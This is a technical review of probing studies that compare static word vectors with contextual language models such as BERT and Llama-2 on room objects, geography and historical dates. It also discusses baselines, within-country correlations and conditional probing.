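BERT was best at assigning objects to rooms, 0.08 ahead of fastText. GloVe was best at parts, ahead of even the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. The trained classifiers scored nearly the same on actions. With cosine similarity alone, Word2Vec and GloVe did better on actions than every contextual model. One alternative similarity measure gave GloVe 0.68, as high as the trained classifier on BERT-large. Word2Vec was the weakest of the three static embeddings on rooms and parts, so a study with it as the only baseline would have found a larger advantage for BERT.

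Much of BERT's weakness on parts comes from the mortise lock, whose parts include the cotter pin and the strike plate. BERT-base scored 0.28 on this object, and GloVe scored 0.68. In a separate test, Henlein and Mehler masked the words between a part and its object. BERT-large generally predicted "used by" instead of "part of", which suggests that it handles the relation itself poorly.

But the parts test may also be easier than it looks. The refrigerator has a butter compartment, a dairy compartment and a freezer compartment, and the door has a top rail, a bottom rail and a lock rail. When the word vectors in each name are averaged, "compartment" makes up half of the average for all three compartments, so a classifier can match them by the shared word without any information about refrigerators. Contextual models can use the same shortcut, but Henlein and Mehler combined their token vectors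 by taking the maximum in each dimension instead of the average, which may preserve the shared word less well.

The datasets are also very small. With 50 objects in the rooms test, Henlein and Mehler found that a score of 0.35 for a single room was not significant at the 1% level. They give no uncertainty for the differences between models, and a few different objects could easily erase GloVe's lead of 0.03 over GPT-J on parts. Henlein and Mehler also warn that the classifiers may have overfitted, and ran no control with shuffled labels. The broad result, that static vectors come close to contextual ones on all three tasks, is more reliable than any particular ranking.

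### Furniture in newer models

Current models can predict fairly well which objects belong in which room. In *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation*, Miura (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B generate 200 layouts for each of four room types and compared them with scans of real rooms. Object frequencies in the generated rooms correlated with those in real rooms of the same type at 0.75 for Qwen and 0.67 for Gemma. Correlations with real rooms of the other types were close to zero.

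The models were much worse at placing objects within a room. In real bathrooms, more objects stand near a wall than their sizes would suggest, and in real living rooms fewer do. Qwen's layouts barely differed in this respect across the four room types, and Gemma's differences did not match the real ones. The models did place related objects together. When Miura moved the bed in a prompt, the night stand moved with it by 79% of the distance for Qwen and 92% for Gemma.

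Miura included no static baseline, but Henlein and Mehler's results suggest that static vectors could reproduce much of the success with room types, since it depends on which objects go with which room. Static vectors would be much worse at placing the night stand, because its position depends on where the bed is in a particular prompt.

### Other explanations for the scores

A tie between Word2Vec and BERT need not mean that both learned the same amount. Later results give little support to the idea that BERT's score suffered because Liétard and colleagues averaged its last four layers, which could lose information about the place as they prepare to predict a word. Gurnee and Tegmark found that accuracy in Llama-2 rises through the first half of the layers and then levels off, and Godey and colleagues found that the best layer was generally the last one. Godey and colleagues' prompt, "Where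 is X in the world?", might bring out the location more than "He lives in X" does, but in Llama-2-70B asking for the location made almost no difference.

Averaging over the tokens of a name better explains GPT-2's poor results. GPT-2 attends only to earlier tokens, so the average mixes the last token's activation, which reflects the whole name, with earlier ones that reflect only part of it. BERT attends in both directions, so averaging should affect it less. Godey and colleagues used only the last token and found that left-to-right models did about as well as BERT-like models of the same size.

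Contextual activations are also crowded together. Liétard and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between cities in the same country and between cities in different countries:

| | Same country | Different countries |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| BERT-base | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| BERT-large | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

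In GPT-2, two cities on different continents look almost as similar as two in the same country. Their vectors may still encode the difference in location, because a large shared component can dominate cosine similarity. For example, two cities with the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 99/101 = 0.98, but a probe can separate them perfectly using only the second number.

Crowding therefore hurts similarity measures much more than trained probes. In the rooms test, RoBERTa scored 0.19 with cosine similarity, below Word2Vec's 0.23, but 0.71 with the neural classifier, above Word2Vec's 0.60. Crowding may also be why the nearest-neighbour rule worked so badly when Dufter and colleagues applied it to BERT's activations. A trained probe can still perform worse if the differences between places are small, because it needs large weights to magnify them, which a fixed penalty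 discourages.

The static embeddings were also trained on far more text than BERT. Word2Vec's vectors come from about 100 billion words of news (150 billion according to Liétard and colleagues), and the GloVe and fastText vectors that Henlein and Mehler used come from 840 and 600 billion. BERT's training text had 3.3 billion. Rare names and technical terms probably benefit most from the extra text, since "cotter pin" may appear only a handful of times in BERT's training text.

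Among the contextual models, however, more training text did not reliably help. RoBERTa was trained on ten times as much text as BERT, but BERT placed cities and countries better in seven of the eight comparisons between models of the same size. GPT-2 was trained on a quarter as much text as RoBERTa but scored 0.65 on the mortise lock, compared with RoBERTa's 0.28.

One static embedding in Henlein and Mehler's study was trained on roughly as little text as BERT. Levy and Goldberg trained it on about two billion words of Wikipedia, using grammatical relations between words as context instead of their distance in the sentence. With the neural classifier, it scored 0.23 on rooms, compared with BERT's 0.78, but 0.65 on actions, close to BERT-base's 0.71. This suggests that BERT learns more about rooms from the same amount of text. But the type of context could also explain the pattern, because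 grammatical relations link verbs to their objects much more directly than they link objects to rooms. Neither study trained Word2Vec and a BERT model on identical text, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

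## Places and historical figures: static vectors against Llama-2

BERT and GPT-2 did not clearly beat Word2Vec, but that might only mean that these models, which are small by later standards, had learned little geography. Gurnee and Tegmark probed much larger models from Meta's Llama-2 family, released in 2023 with up to 70 billion parameters. They predicted where places lie with an R² of up to 0.91, and when historical figures died with an R² of up to 0.84. They did not test a static baseline, but Barenholtz later ran one with the same training and test names. Averaged word vectors fell well short of Llama-2. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles came close to it on dates but not on places.

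### What Gurnee and Tegmark measured

The world places come from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and include cities, lakes and buildings. Gurnee and Tegmark kept only places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views in three years, because they did not expect a model to know very obscure ones. About a quarter of the names ended in a state or province. Gurnee and Tegmark reworded these, turning "Dallas County, Iowa" into "Iowa's Dallas County", because they probed the activation of the last token and did not want that token to belong to the word "Iowa".

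The dataset of historical figures contains up to 350 of the best-known people who died in each decade from 1000 BC to 2000 AD. A person's Wikidata identifier serves as a rough measure of fame. Four other datasets cover places in the United States, places in New York City, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the dates of *New York Times* headlines.

| Dataset | Items | R², Llama-2-7B | R², Llama-2-70B |
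|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

These scores come from ridge probes on a layer 60% of the way through each model, and the scores for places are averages over latitude and longitude. Llama-2-13B scored between the other two models on every dataset. Replacing the linear probe with a neural probe of 256 hidden units raised the 70B model's score for world places only from 0.91 to 0.93 and slightly lowered its scores on some other datasets, so a linear probe seems to miss little.

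### Their own checks

Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could get a high R² even if the model doesn't represent coordinates. Suppose the activations contain a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. To predict latitude, a probe could multiply the feature for France by 46, the feature for Kenya by 0 and so on, and add up the results. It would place every town at the middle latitude of its country and score very well. But the model would only represent which country a town is in, and the probe would have learned where the countries are from its training labels.

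To test this, they left out one country at a time, trained the probe on the rest of the world and tested it on the missing country. They did the same with centuries for historical figures and boroughs for New York. They measured proximity error, the share of items whose predictions land closer to the target's true position than the target's own prediction does. Random predictions score 0.5, and lower is better.

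For Llama-2-70B, the error for world places rose from 0.07 to 0.16. For historical figures it hardly changed (0.115 to 0.119), and for New York it rose from 0.26 to 0.43, which is not much better than chance. The probe tended to place a country left out of its training data in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model represents position itself, but conceded that a hierarchy of features could produce the same result. For example, a feature for Western Europe would lead the probe to place France near Germany even if its training data included no French towns.

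The other checks were more reassuring. A probe trained without one type of place, such as natural landmarks, still worked fairly well on that type (an error of 0.15, compared with 0.11 when the training set included it). The main exception was entertainment, where the error rose from 0.16 to 0.27. Putting ten random tokens before a name lowered the scores more than expected, and writing the name in capitals lowered them less.

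They concluded that Llama-2 has "basic ingredients of a world model", using "world model" to mean a compact internal model of whatever produced the text, rather than a huge collection of separate correlations. They did not claim to have found a complete world model. A map and a timeline are not a causal model of how the world changes, and the researchers only conjectured that such a model builds on them.

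### The same names without context

Barenholtz replaced the activations with the average of the static vectors for the words in each name. This limits what a linear probe can do. If w stands for the probe's weights, and v₁ and v₂ for the vectors of two words, then

w·(v₁ + v₂)/2 = (w·v₁ + w·v₂)/2

so the probe in effect gives each word its own latitude and averages them. If it gives "Caspian" a latitude of 54 and "Sea" a latitude of 30, it puts the Caspian Sea at 42 degrees north, which is about right. It can't do the same for St. Peter's Basilica, because neither "Peter" nor "Basilica" points to Rome and the probe never considers the words together.

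Wikipedia2Vec's entity vectors avoid this problem, since each article has its own vector. They cover 89% of the places and 63% of the figures, so the table gives separate scores for the covered items.

| R² | Places, all covered | Places with an entity vector | Year of death, all covered | Year of death, with an entity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
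| Word2Vec, averaged words | 0.56 | | 0.42 | |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Wikipedia2Vec entity vectors | | 0.79 | | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

"All covered" means every test name with at least one word in the static vocabulary, which includes 85% to 92% of places, depending on the embedding, and nearly all historical figures.

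The averaged vectors did worse here than in Barenholtz's earlier test on 100 cities, where R² for coordinates ranged from 0.66 to 0.87. Most of those cities were well known and had short names, while the larger dataset includes many railway stations, counties and churches. Word2Vec did better than GloVe on places but worse on dates. GloVe's sources include Wikipedia, which probably mentions medieval bishops more often than the news articles used to train Word2Vec.

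Entity vectors did much better than averaged word vectors. They tied with Pythia-2.8B on places and beat it on dates, where they came within 0.02 R² of Llama-2-7B. The language model's advantage would look modest if R² were the only measure.

The median error for places was 2,448 km with entity vectors, about the distance from Paris to Moscow, and 758 km with Llama-2-7B, about the distance from London to Zurich. R² understates this difference because it depends on squared errors, so a few places predicted on the wrong side of the world can outweigh thousands of good predictions. The unexplained variance is 0.21 for entity vectors and about 0.10 for Llama-2, so the root-mean-square error is only about 1.4 times as large for entity vectors, while the median error is more than three times as large. Llama-2 evidently gets most places nearly right and a minority badly wrong.

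The median error for entity vectors is also about twice the 1,159 km that Konkol and colleagues got from latent semantic analysis. But they tested only cities, removed ambiguous names where they could, and predicted a point on a globe. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe predicts longitude as an ordinary number, so it treats Fiji and Samoa, which lie on either side of the 180-degree line, as nearly 360 degrees apart.

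### How much the spelling gives away

A simpler baseline than static vectors may also do well on these names. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) predicted the same coordinates and dates from spelling alone. It counted every run of two to four characters in each name, then made predictions from those counts with whichever of a ridge probe, a neural network and a set of decision trees did best on validation data. R² was 0.61 for world places and 0.60 for historical figures.

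These scores are slightly higher than those of the best averaged word vectors, although the character counts use no text except the names themselves. The training set has tens of thousands of labelled names, and a predictor trained on enough place names that begin with "Iowa's" can locate the next one without any outside knowledge. People's names can also hint at when they lived, because names change over the centuries.

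A probe on averaged word vectors can use the same shortcut. If "Iowa" appears in many training names, the probe can learn a latitude for it from the labels, almost regardless of what its vector represents. Some of the 0.5 to 0.6 may therefore not come from co-occurrence in text. Earlier tests on single cities are still evidence that the vectors encode location, because they worked with only a few hundred training examples and much less repetition. Testing the probe only on names that share no words with the training names would show how much each source contributes.

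Llama-2's own input embeddings are also static vectors. Given the average embedding of a name's tokens, a linear probe assigns each token a latitude and averages those, just as it does with the words in GloVe. Such a probe can only use which tokens occur in the name, and Garg's scores give a rough idea of how accurate that could make it. Accuracy rises through the first half of Llama-2's layers, so attention and the MLPs evidently add a good deal to what the input embeddings provide.

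Llama-2-70B closes 77% of the gap between the spelling baseline and a perfect score for world places, 58% for historical figures, and almost none for New York. Spelling alone has an R² of 0.33 on New York (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37), so the 70B model's 0.36 is no clear improvement and the 7B model's 0.22 is worse. Many of the New York names contain a borough or a street number. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model did relatively best on New York and suggested that larger models might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg points out that larger models may simply make better use of the clues in the names.

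### Knowing only the country

To find out how much of the score depends on countries, Barenholtz calculated the R² of a group-mean oracle, a hypothetical predictor that is given each place's country and always predicts that country's average position. The oracle's R² is at least 0.96, higher than Llama-2-70B's 0.91. A model could therefore beat every published score on this dataset without any information about where places lie within their countries.

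R² can be high even when a probe makes local mistakes. Suppose one country has towns at latitudes 40 and 44, and another has towns at 10 and 14. The oracle predicts 42 for the first two and 12 for the others. Its squared errors add up to 16 and the squared distances from the overall mean add up to 916, so its R² is 0.98. A probe that swaps the two towns in each country gets their north-south order wrong every time, but its squared errors add up to only 64, so its R² is still 0.93.

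Within-group correlation measures how well the predictions track true positions within each country, which R² misses here. It is the correlation between the true positions and the predictions after subtracting each country's average from both. In the example, the true values become −2, 2, −2 and 2, and the predictions become 2, −2, 2 and −2, so the correlation is −1.

On the real places, the within-country correlation for Llama-2-7B was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. For Pythia-2.8B it was 0.20 and 0.12. Both models' probes therefore capture only a little about where places lie within a country. One reason is that at most 4% of the variance lies within countries, so local detail can improve a probe's fit only slightly. After Barenholtz removed the country information from the activations, a new probe ordered places within countries better, which suggests that the activations contain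 more local detail than the original probes captured.

The same test gives even weaker results for historical figures. The within-century correlation was 0.12 for Llama-2-7B, 0.10 for Pythia-2.8B, and 0.05 for GloVe and Word2Vec. An oracle given only the century has an R² of 0.996. These low correlations may not mean that the models represent only the century in which a person lived.

However, errors of the size these probes make would produce such low correlations anyway. Dates spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of 29 years, compared with roughly 455 years for all the figures in the test set. Take a probe that follows time smoothly, with no notion of centuries, and has Llama-2's R² of 0.78. Least-squares fitting pulls predictions towards the mean, so for someone who died 29 years later, its prediction is on average only about 0.78 × 29 = 23 years later. The predictions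 scatter around this trend with a standard deviation of

√(0.78 × 0.22) × 455 = 188 years

which gives a within-century correlation of

23 / √(23² + 188²) = 0.12

This is exactly the value for Llama-2. With an R² of 0.70, the calculation gives 0.10, which is the value for Pythia, and with GloVe's R² of 0.50 it gives 0.06. The within-century results therefore add almost no information beyond R². A century is too short a period to test probes whose median error is about 100 years or more.

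Barenholtz split the figures more coarsely into three eras, with boundaries at the years 500 and 1400. Using only the era gives an R² of 0.80, about the same as the entity vectors and Llama-2. The vectors and Llama-2 may encode more than the era, but this score requires little precision.

For places, the calculation gives a within-country correlation of up to 0.48 for Llama-2, more than the actual 0.35 and 0.23, so the probe may depend more on countries than on positions. But the calculation assumes that errors are about equally large everywhere, which fits Llama-2 poorly because it has many small errors and a few enormous ones.

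Country names appear less important in a larger test than in the experiment on 100 cities, where removing the directions that distinguish them more than halved GloVe's R² for latitude. When Barenholtz repeated the removal on 33,500 places, R² fell by only about 0.10, from 0.47. Removing the directions of random words with similar frequencies lowered it by 0.03. Country names still mattered more than any other group of words, but most of the signal remained without them, and the larger effect in the first experiment was probably due in large part to its small sample.

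### Leaving out a continent

When Gurnee and Tegmark left out a country, its neighbours remained in the training data. Barenholtz made the test harder by leaving out whole continents, and did the same for historical figures using five periods of roughly equal size. The table compares the resulting R² with the R² from a random split of the same items.

| Random split → group left out | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
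|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 → −0.52 | 0.55 → −0.89 | 0.50 → −0.11 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 → −0.40 | 0.60 → −0.94 | 0.43 → −0.16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.75 → −0.31 | 0.79 → −0.74 | 0.68 → 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 → −0.22 | 0.89 → −0.64 | 0.78 → 0.19 |

For places, every method did worse than always predicting the mean. Llama-2's median error for the Americas was 152 degrees of longitude. For dates, both language models did slightly better than predicting the mean.

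It is tempting to conclude that Llama-2 has no map, only a collection of regions whose positions the probe memorises. But a model with a perfect globe would also fail the longitude test. Suppose it represented each place on the equator by two numbers, cos x and sin x, where x is the longitude. A linear probe that fits places at 0, 90 and 150 degrees east exactly is

longitude = 76.9 − 76.9 cos x + 13.1 sin x

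For a place at 90 degrees west, cos x is 0 and sin x is −1, so the probe predicts 64 degrees east, an error of 154 degrees. Llama-2's median error for the Americas is almost the same. The globe is perfect, but longitude is not a linear function of its coordinates, and the probe was not trained on the part of the globe where the nonlinearity matters.

Latitude is a better test. On a globe, a place's distance north or south of the equatorial plane is proportional to the sine of its latitude, which is close to linear over most of the inhabited range, and the other continents include places as far north as Europe. If Llama-2 represented places as on a globe, a probe trained without European data should therefore get Europe's latitudes about right. Its median error for them was 34 degrees, hardly better than GloVe's 38. This is stronger evidence against a single map that covers all continents,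 at least in a form that a linear probe can recover. The probe may still have picked up some feature that correlates with latitude elsewhere but not in Europe, such as the language of the names.

The results for periods also depend on where the excluded period falls in the timeline. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, Llama-2's median error was 97 years when the probe's training data excluded the whole period, compared with 101 years for all figures in a random split. Always guessing the average date of the other periods would be off by more than 300 years, so the probe evidently placed the unseen period correctly between its neighbours. GloVe's median error for the same period was 183 years, close to its usual 174, which suggests that filling a gap in the timeline does not require a language model.

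The errors grew outside the range of the training data. Llama-2's median error was 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest, and GloVe's was 644 and 398, so Llama-2 and the static vectors failed in much the same way. The theory of co-occurrence predicts something like this. If the years lie along a curve, a linear probe fitted to one stretch can work well there and be badly wrong elsewhere. We therefore can't conclude from the failure whether the underlying timeline is real.

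### Whether the entity vectors are a fair baseline

One advantage entity vectors have over Llama-2 is that the person or place is already identified, which is a large part of the task. Replacing averaged fastText vectors with entity vectors raised R² by almost 0.2 for both places and dates, although the training text and method also changed.

The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the dataset. Yamada and colleagues' program skips tables and infoboxes, so it does not read the coordinates and dates that many articles list there. It relies on links instead. Wikipedia's editors normally link a name only the first time it appears on a page, so the program adds more links automatically.

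These links can nearly reveal the answers. Many Wikipedia articles about individual years list people who died that year and link to their articles, so training pushes each person's vector towards predicting the article for that year. Articles about towns similarly link to their region and country. Llama-2 may have been trained on much of the same text, but its training did not single out these links or give each person a separate vector.

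The items without an entity vector are also harder. Llama-2's R² for them was about 0.70 for places and 0.68 for dates, compared with 0.90 and 0.82 for the items with one. The gap for dates is partly because the figures without a vector died within a narrower range of years, which lowers R² even if the errors stay the same. R² fell by similar amounts for GloVe and fastText, so leaving out these items probably doesn't favour either Llama-2 or the static vectors. But more than a third of the historical figures have no entity vector, and Llama-2 still predicts their dates fairly well.

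Barenholtz replies that the entity vectors are an existence proof that learned associations can support accurate predictions without any processing of sentences, even if Llama-2 works differently. A high R² is therefore not enough to infer a world model. If a table of fixed vectors can reach 0.80 on dates, a language model's 0.82 cannot by itself show that it has anything other than learned associations. This holds even though Wikipedia's links help the vectors, because links between articles are associations too.

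The proof covers only the accuracy that the static vectors reach. It works well for dates, where the difference in R² is tiny. For places, it shows that associations can reach an R² of 0.79 with a median error of 2,448 km, but not that they can reduce the error to 758 km. Better static vectors, or the same vectors with more detailed local links, might do so, but nobody has shown this on these places. Llama-2 also succeeds at identifying the right person or place from a name, which the entity baseline does not have to do. This is closer to recognising names than to having a map, so it supports a claim about what Llama-2 knows more than one about how it represents space.

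### Newer and larger models

Llama-2-7B is the largest model that Barenholtz tested directly. Gurnee and Tegmark published results for the 70B version on the same test split, so the static scores can be compared with those too. The 70B model scores 0.91 for places and 0.84 for dates, while averaged fastText vectors score 0.59 and 0.57. The published results don't include within-country correlations or tests that leave out a whole continent, and Barenholtz accepts that much larger models might do better on both.

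More recent work on these datasets has often used the same model. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) looks for curved representations of time and space in Llama-2-7B, using the US places and the songs, films and books. Godey and colleagues tested a wider range of model sizes and found that larger models were no less biased towards the Global North, and that accuracy for a country was correlated with how often its name occurred in the training data. We would expect this correlation if the models learned geography mostly from how often places are mentioned, but also if they built a proper map from text, because they would have less text to learn from for rarely mentioned countries.

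Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, tested commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI that turn a whole text into one vector. They built an axis for longitude without training a probe, by subtracting the vectors of places at one extreme from those of places at the other, and then ordered the other places along it. With Google's text-embedding-004 and only two pairs of extreme places, the positions of well-known sites correlated with their true latitudes at 0.80 and true longitudes at 0.94.

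They also used the most-viewed populated places from Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset, divided into three ranges of longitude. Their score was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It was 0.79 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.45 from Budapest to Tokyo and 0.85 from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. But each text included the country, as in "Manhattan, United States". Since the country alone accounts for nearly all the variance in position, these scores may have required little information about the cities themselves.

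Feuerstein and colleagues studied dates using news articles from 2020 to 2025. The models could order days between the examples that defined the axis, but the order became unreliable for days before or after them. They suggest that the axis follows the changing topics of the news rather than time in general. Static vectors could presumably follow those topics too. The study included no static baseline, so the comparison with Llama-2-7B remains the best available evidence on how much context adds for these places and people.

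## Measuring what a language model adds to the baseline

For year of death, the R² of Llama-2-7B was only 0.02 higher than that of the static entity vectors. Llama-2 could still add a lot of information to them, because two representations with similar scores may get different people right. A probe given both would then do much better than a probe given either one. Conditional probing measures this gain directly. A related method subtracts the part of the activations that the static vectors can predict and probes the rest.

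### Why subtracting scores can mislead

Suppose a probe has to label 1,000 words in running text as nouns or verbs. In 900 cases the word is its usual part of speech, and in 100 it is not, like "chair" in "they chair the meeting". The static baseline assigns 1 to words that are usually nouns and −1 to words that are usually verbs, so it labels only those 900 correctly.

A representation could instead cover only the unusual cases, with a value of 1 for an unusual noun, −1 for an unusual verb and 0 for every ordinary word. For the ordinary words, the probe can only guess "noun", and we can suppose that guess is right 500 times.

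| Input to the probe | Ordinary cases right | Unusual cases right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static baseline | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| Representation | 500 | 100 | 60% |
| Both | 900 | 100 | 100% |

A linear probe given both inputs can add the first number to twice the second. For "chair", this gives 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, which correctly labels the word as a verb. The representation supplies everything the baseline lacks, even though it scores 30 points lower.

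Hewitt and colleagues call the usual subtraction baselined probing:

score(activation) − score(baseline)

Their alternative, conditional probing, gives the baseline to both probes:

score(baseline and activation) − score(baseline and zeros)

The zeros only keep the two inputs the same length. In the example, baselined probing gives 60 − 90 = −30 points and conditional probing gives 100 − 90 = 10 points.

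In principle, the conditional result is never smaller than the baselined one, because a probe with both inputs can give the baseline a weight of zero. Subtraction therefore gives a lower limit on what the activations add. For year of death, the lower limit on the gain over entity vectors is 0.02. If the two probes' errors were unrelated, averaging their predictions would leave only about (0.20 + 0.18)/4 = 0.095 of the variance unexplained, for an R² of about 0.90 and a gain of about 0.10. The errors are probably related, since obscure people are hard for both probes, so the real gain should lie between 0.02 and about 0.10.

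### Usable information

In standard information theory, a language model cannot add information to a text, because its activations are computed from the text alone. An encrypted document likewise contains as much information about its topic as the readable version, if the reader has unlimited time to break the code. By the same standard, giving every sentence its own arbitrary number would be as informative as running it through BERT.

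Hewitt and colleagues extend an earlier concept called usable information, which includes only what a chosen family of probes can extract. An encrypted document contains almost no usable information for linear probes. Decrypting it creates usable information, and a language model can also create it by making a property easier for the probes to extract.

The unit is the bit. If a probe gives the right answer a probability of p, its remaining uncertainty is −log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 2 bits for a quarter. Averaging this over many items, for the best probe in the family, gives the uncertainty H. The information that an activation adds to a baseline is then

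H(property given baseline) − H(property given baseline and activation)

For instance, if a probe gives every correct tag a probability of 0.8 using the baseline alone, the uncertainty is 0.32 bits. If adding the activation raises the probability to 0.9, the uncertainty falls to 0.15 bits, so the activation adds 0.17 bits. Unlike accuracy, this measure also increases when the probe becomes more confident in an answer that was already right.

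### What survives in deeper layers

Hewitt and Liang had found that a probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on its second, and suspected that the first layer merely made word identity easier to read. Conditional probing can check this by using the model's own input embedding as the baseline. Hewitt and colleagues did so with linear probes for five properties. The results are in bits:

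| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, detailed tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For the 17 tags, the first layer's lead shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so the suspicion was about half right. The second layer loses some of the information in the input embedding, which baselined probing counts as a loss of grammatical information.

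For sentiment in the first layer, the conditional result is slightly lower than the baselined one, which should be impossible in theory. In practice, probes trained on limited data can do slightly worse when given extra inputs, so differences of 0.01 bits in this table mean little.

The two methods give more clearly different results on RoBERTa, which has twelve layers. Baselined probing suggests that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing suggests that only the information already in the input embedding fades, while information the model derives from context persists. Conditioning on the input embedding also reduces the differences between layers for grammatical relations, but it does not change the pattern for named entities or sentiment.

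### Subtracting what static vectors predict

Barenholtz approached the same question from the other side, using the places and historical figures from Gurnee and Tegmark's study. The procedure for each language model was:

1. Take the static vector for each name (300 numbers) and the model's activation (4,096 numbers for Llama-2-7B).
2. On the training names, fit a ridge regression that predicts the activation from the static vector.
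3. Subtract the predicted activation from the real one for every name, including the test names.
4. Train a new probe on the remainder and score it on the test names.

Coordinates and dates play no role until the last step, so the subtraction cannot target them directly.

| | R² before | R² after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, latitude and longitude | 0.88 | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Llama-2-7B, year of death | 0.78 | 0.29 to 0.33 |
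| Pythia-2.8B, latitude and longitude | 0.76 and 0.79 | 0.20 to 0.29 |
| Pythia-2.8B, year of death | 0.70 | 0.21 to 0.25 |

The exact result depends on which static embedding Barenholtz used. In every case the subtraction removed a third or less of the variance in the activations, but more than half of the probe's score.

Two controls rule out simpler explanations. Any large removal might damage a probe, so Barenholtz also removed random directions that account for the same share of the variance. The regression itself might also do damage, so Barenholtz repeated the procedure with static vectors assigned to the wrong names. Neither control changed the scores much.

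The size of the drop is less surprising than it looks. For ordinary least squares, the scores obey a simple rule:

R²(static and activation) = R²(static) + R²(activation after subtraction)

Barenholtz also ran a probe on the activations with the static vectors appended, which gives the left-hand side. Appending them raised R² by at most 0.01, so for Llama-2 it is still about 0.88. GloVe alone scores 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, so the rule predicts that 0.41 and 0.35 will remain after the subtraction. With Word2Vec's scores of 0.54 and 0.57, it predicts 0.34 and 0.31. These predictions are close to the actual range of 0.27 to 0.39, and the ridge penalties and held-out names could explain the difference. For year of death, the rule predicts 0.28 and 0.36, also close to the actual results.

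Conditional probing also measures the right-hand term in this rule, with R² as the score, so the two methods give nearly the same result here. Llama-2 adds roughly 0.3 to 0.4 to the R² of averaged word vectors. Plain subtraction would have given about the same number, because the activations contain nearly everything about location and date that a linear probe can get from the word vectors. The warning about subtraction still applies to the entity vectors, since Barenholtz appended only word vectors.

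### Why overlap does not show origin

Subtracting GloVe's predictions would lower the score of even a perfect map by a similar amount, so the drop in Llama-2's score doesn't show that more than half of its geography comes from word associations. Suppose we replaced Llama-2's activations with an atlas that gives the true latitude and longitude of every place. A probe on the atlas would have an R² of 1. GloVe predicts 47% of the variance in latitude, so subtracting its predictions would lower the score for latitude to about 0.53, even though the atlas doesn't come from word counts.

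The subtraction removes everything that correlates with the static vectors, however the model learned it. Llama-2 might have learned where Lyon is from the words that tend to appear near "Lyon", or from sentences that state its location. Either way, GloVe would predict part of the result. The experiment still shows that the two representations overlap a great deal. Barenholtz is similarly cautious, and the paper suggests testing items whose described location or date conflicts with what their names and neighbouring words suggest. For example, the text might place a town with a Spanish name in northern Canada. Word associations would then give a different answer from a model that combines the facts in the text.

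### Removing the country

Static vectors and activations might overlap only because both indicate which country a place is in. To test this, Barenholtz predicted the activations from the country alone, or from the century alone for historical figures, then subtracted the prediction and trained new probes on the remainder. R² fell to 0.01 or less for both models, on both coordinates and dates.

This result is also less dramatic than it sounds, because at most 4% of the variance in coordinates lies within countries. Even the atlas could score no more than 0.04 after its country averages were removed. It is more useful to measure how well the new probe orders places within each country.

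| Within-country correlation | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original probe | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Llama-2-7B, new probe after removing country | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Pythia-2.8B, original probe | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-2.8B, new probe after removing country | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The new probes do much better at this, although their input contains less information. The improvement must come from their new weights rather than from knowing the country. Subtracting a country's average activation shifts all of a linear probe's predictions for that country by the same amount, so with the old weights the order within the country would not change. The original probe's weights were fitted to reduce the total error, nearly all of which depends on getting the country right, so they made little use of the local detail that the activations already contained.

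Another of Barenholtz's tests suggests that the original probe's predictions are of little use for locating places within a country, because their scatter there is mostly error. Replacing each prediction with the average of the probe's predictions for the true country raised Llama-2's R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, even though it discards all local detail.

A low within-country correlation from a probe trained on the whole world is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks information about local geography. This also applies to static vectors such as GloVe, whose original within-country correlations of only 0.06 and 0.05 came from probes trained on the whole world.

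Barenholtz's next step indirectly indicates how much local detail GloVe contains. After removing the country from both the activations and the static vectors, Barenholtz also subtracted whatever the remaining static vectors could predict. Llama-2's within-country correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.46 for latitude and from 0.53 to 0.39 for longitude. Removing random directions of equal variance instead left the correlations at 0.54 and 0.52. The subtraction lowered the squared correlation by about 0.09 for latitude and 0.13 for longitude. If the rule for R² roughly holds here too, probes trained specifically on local position should get correlations of at least 0.3 from the static vectors.

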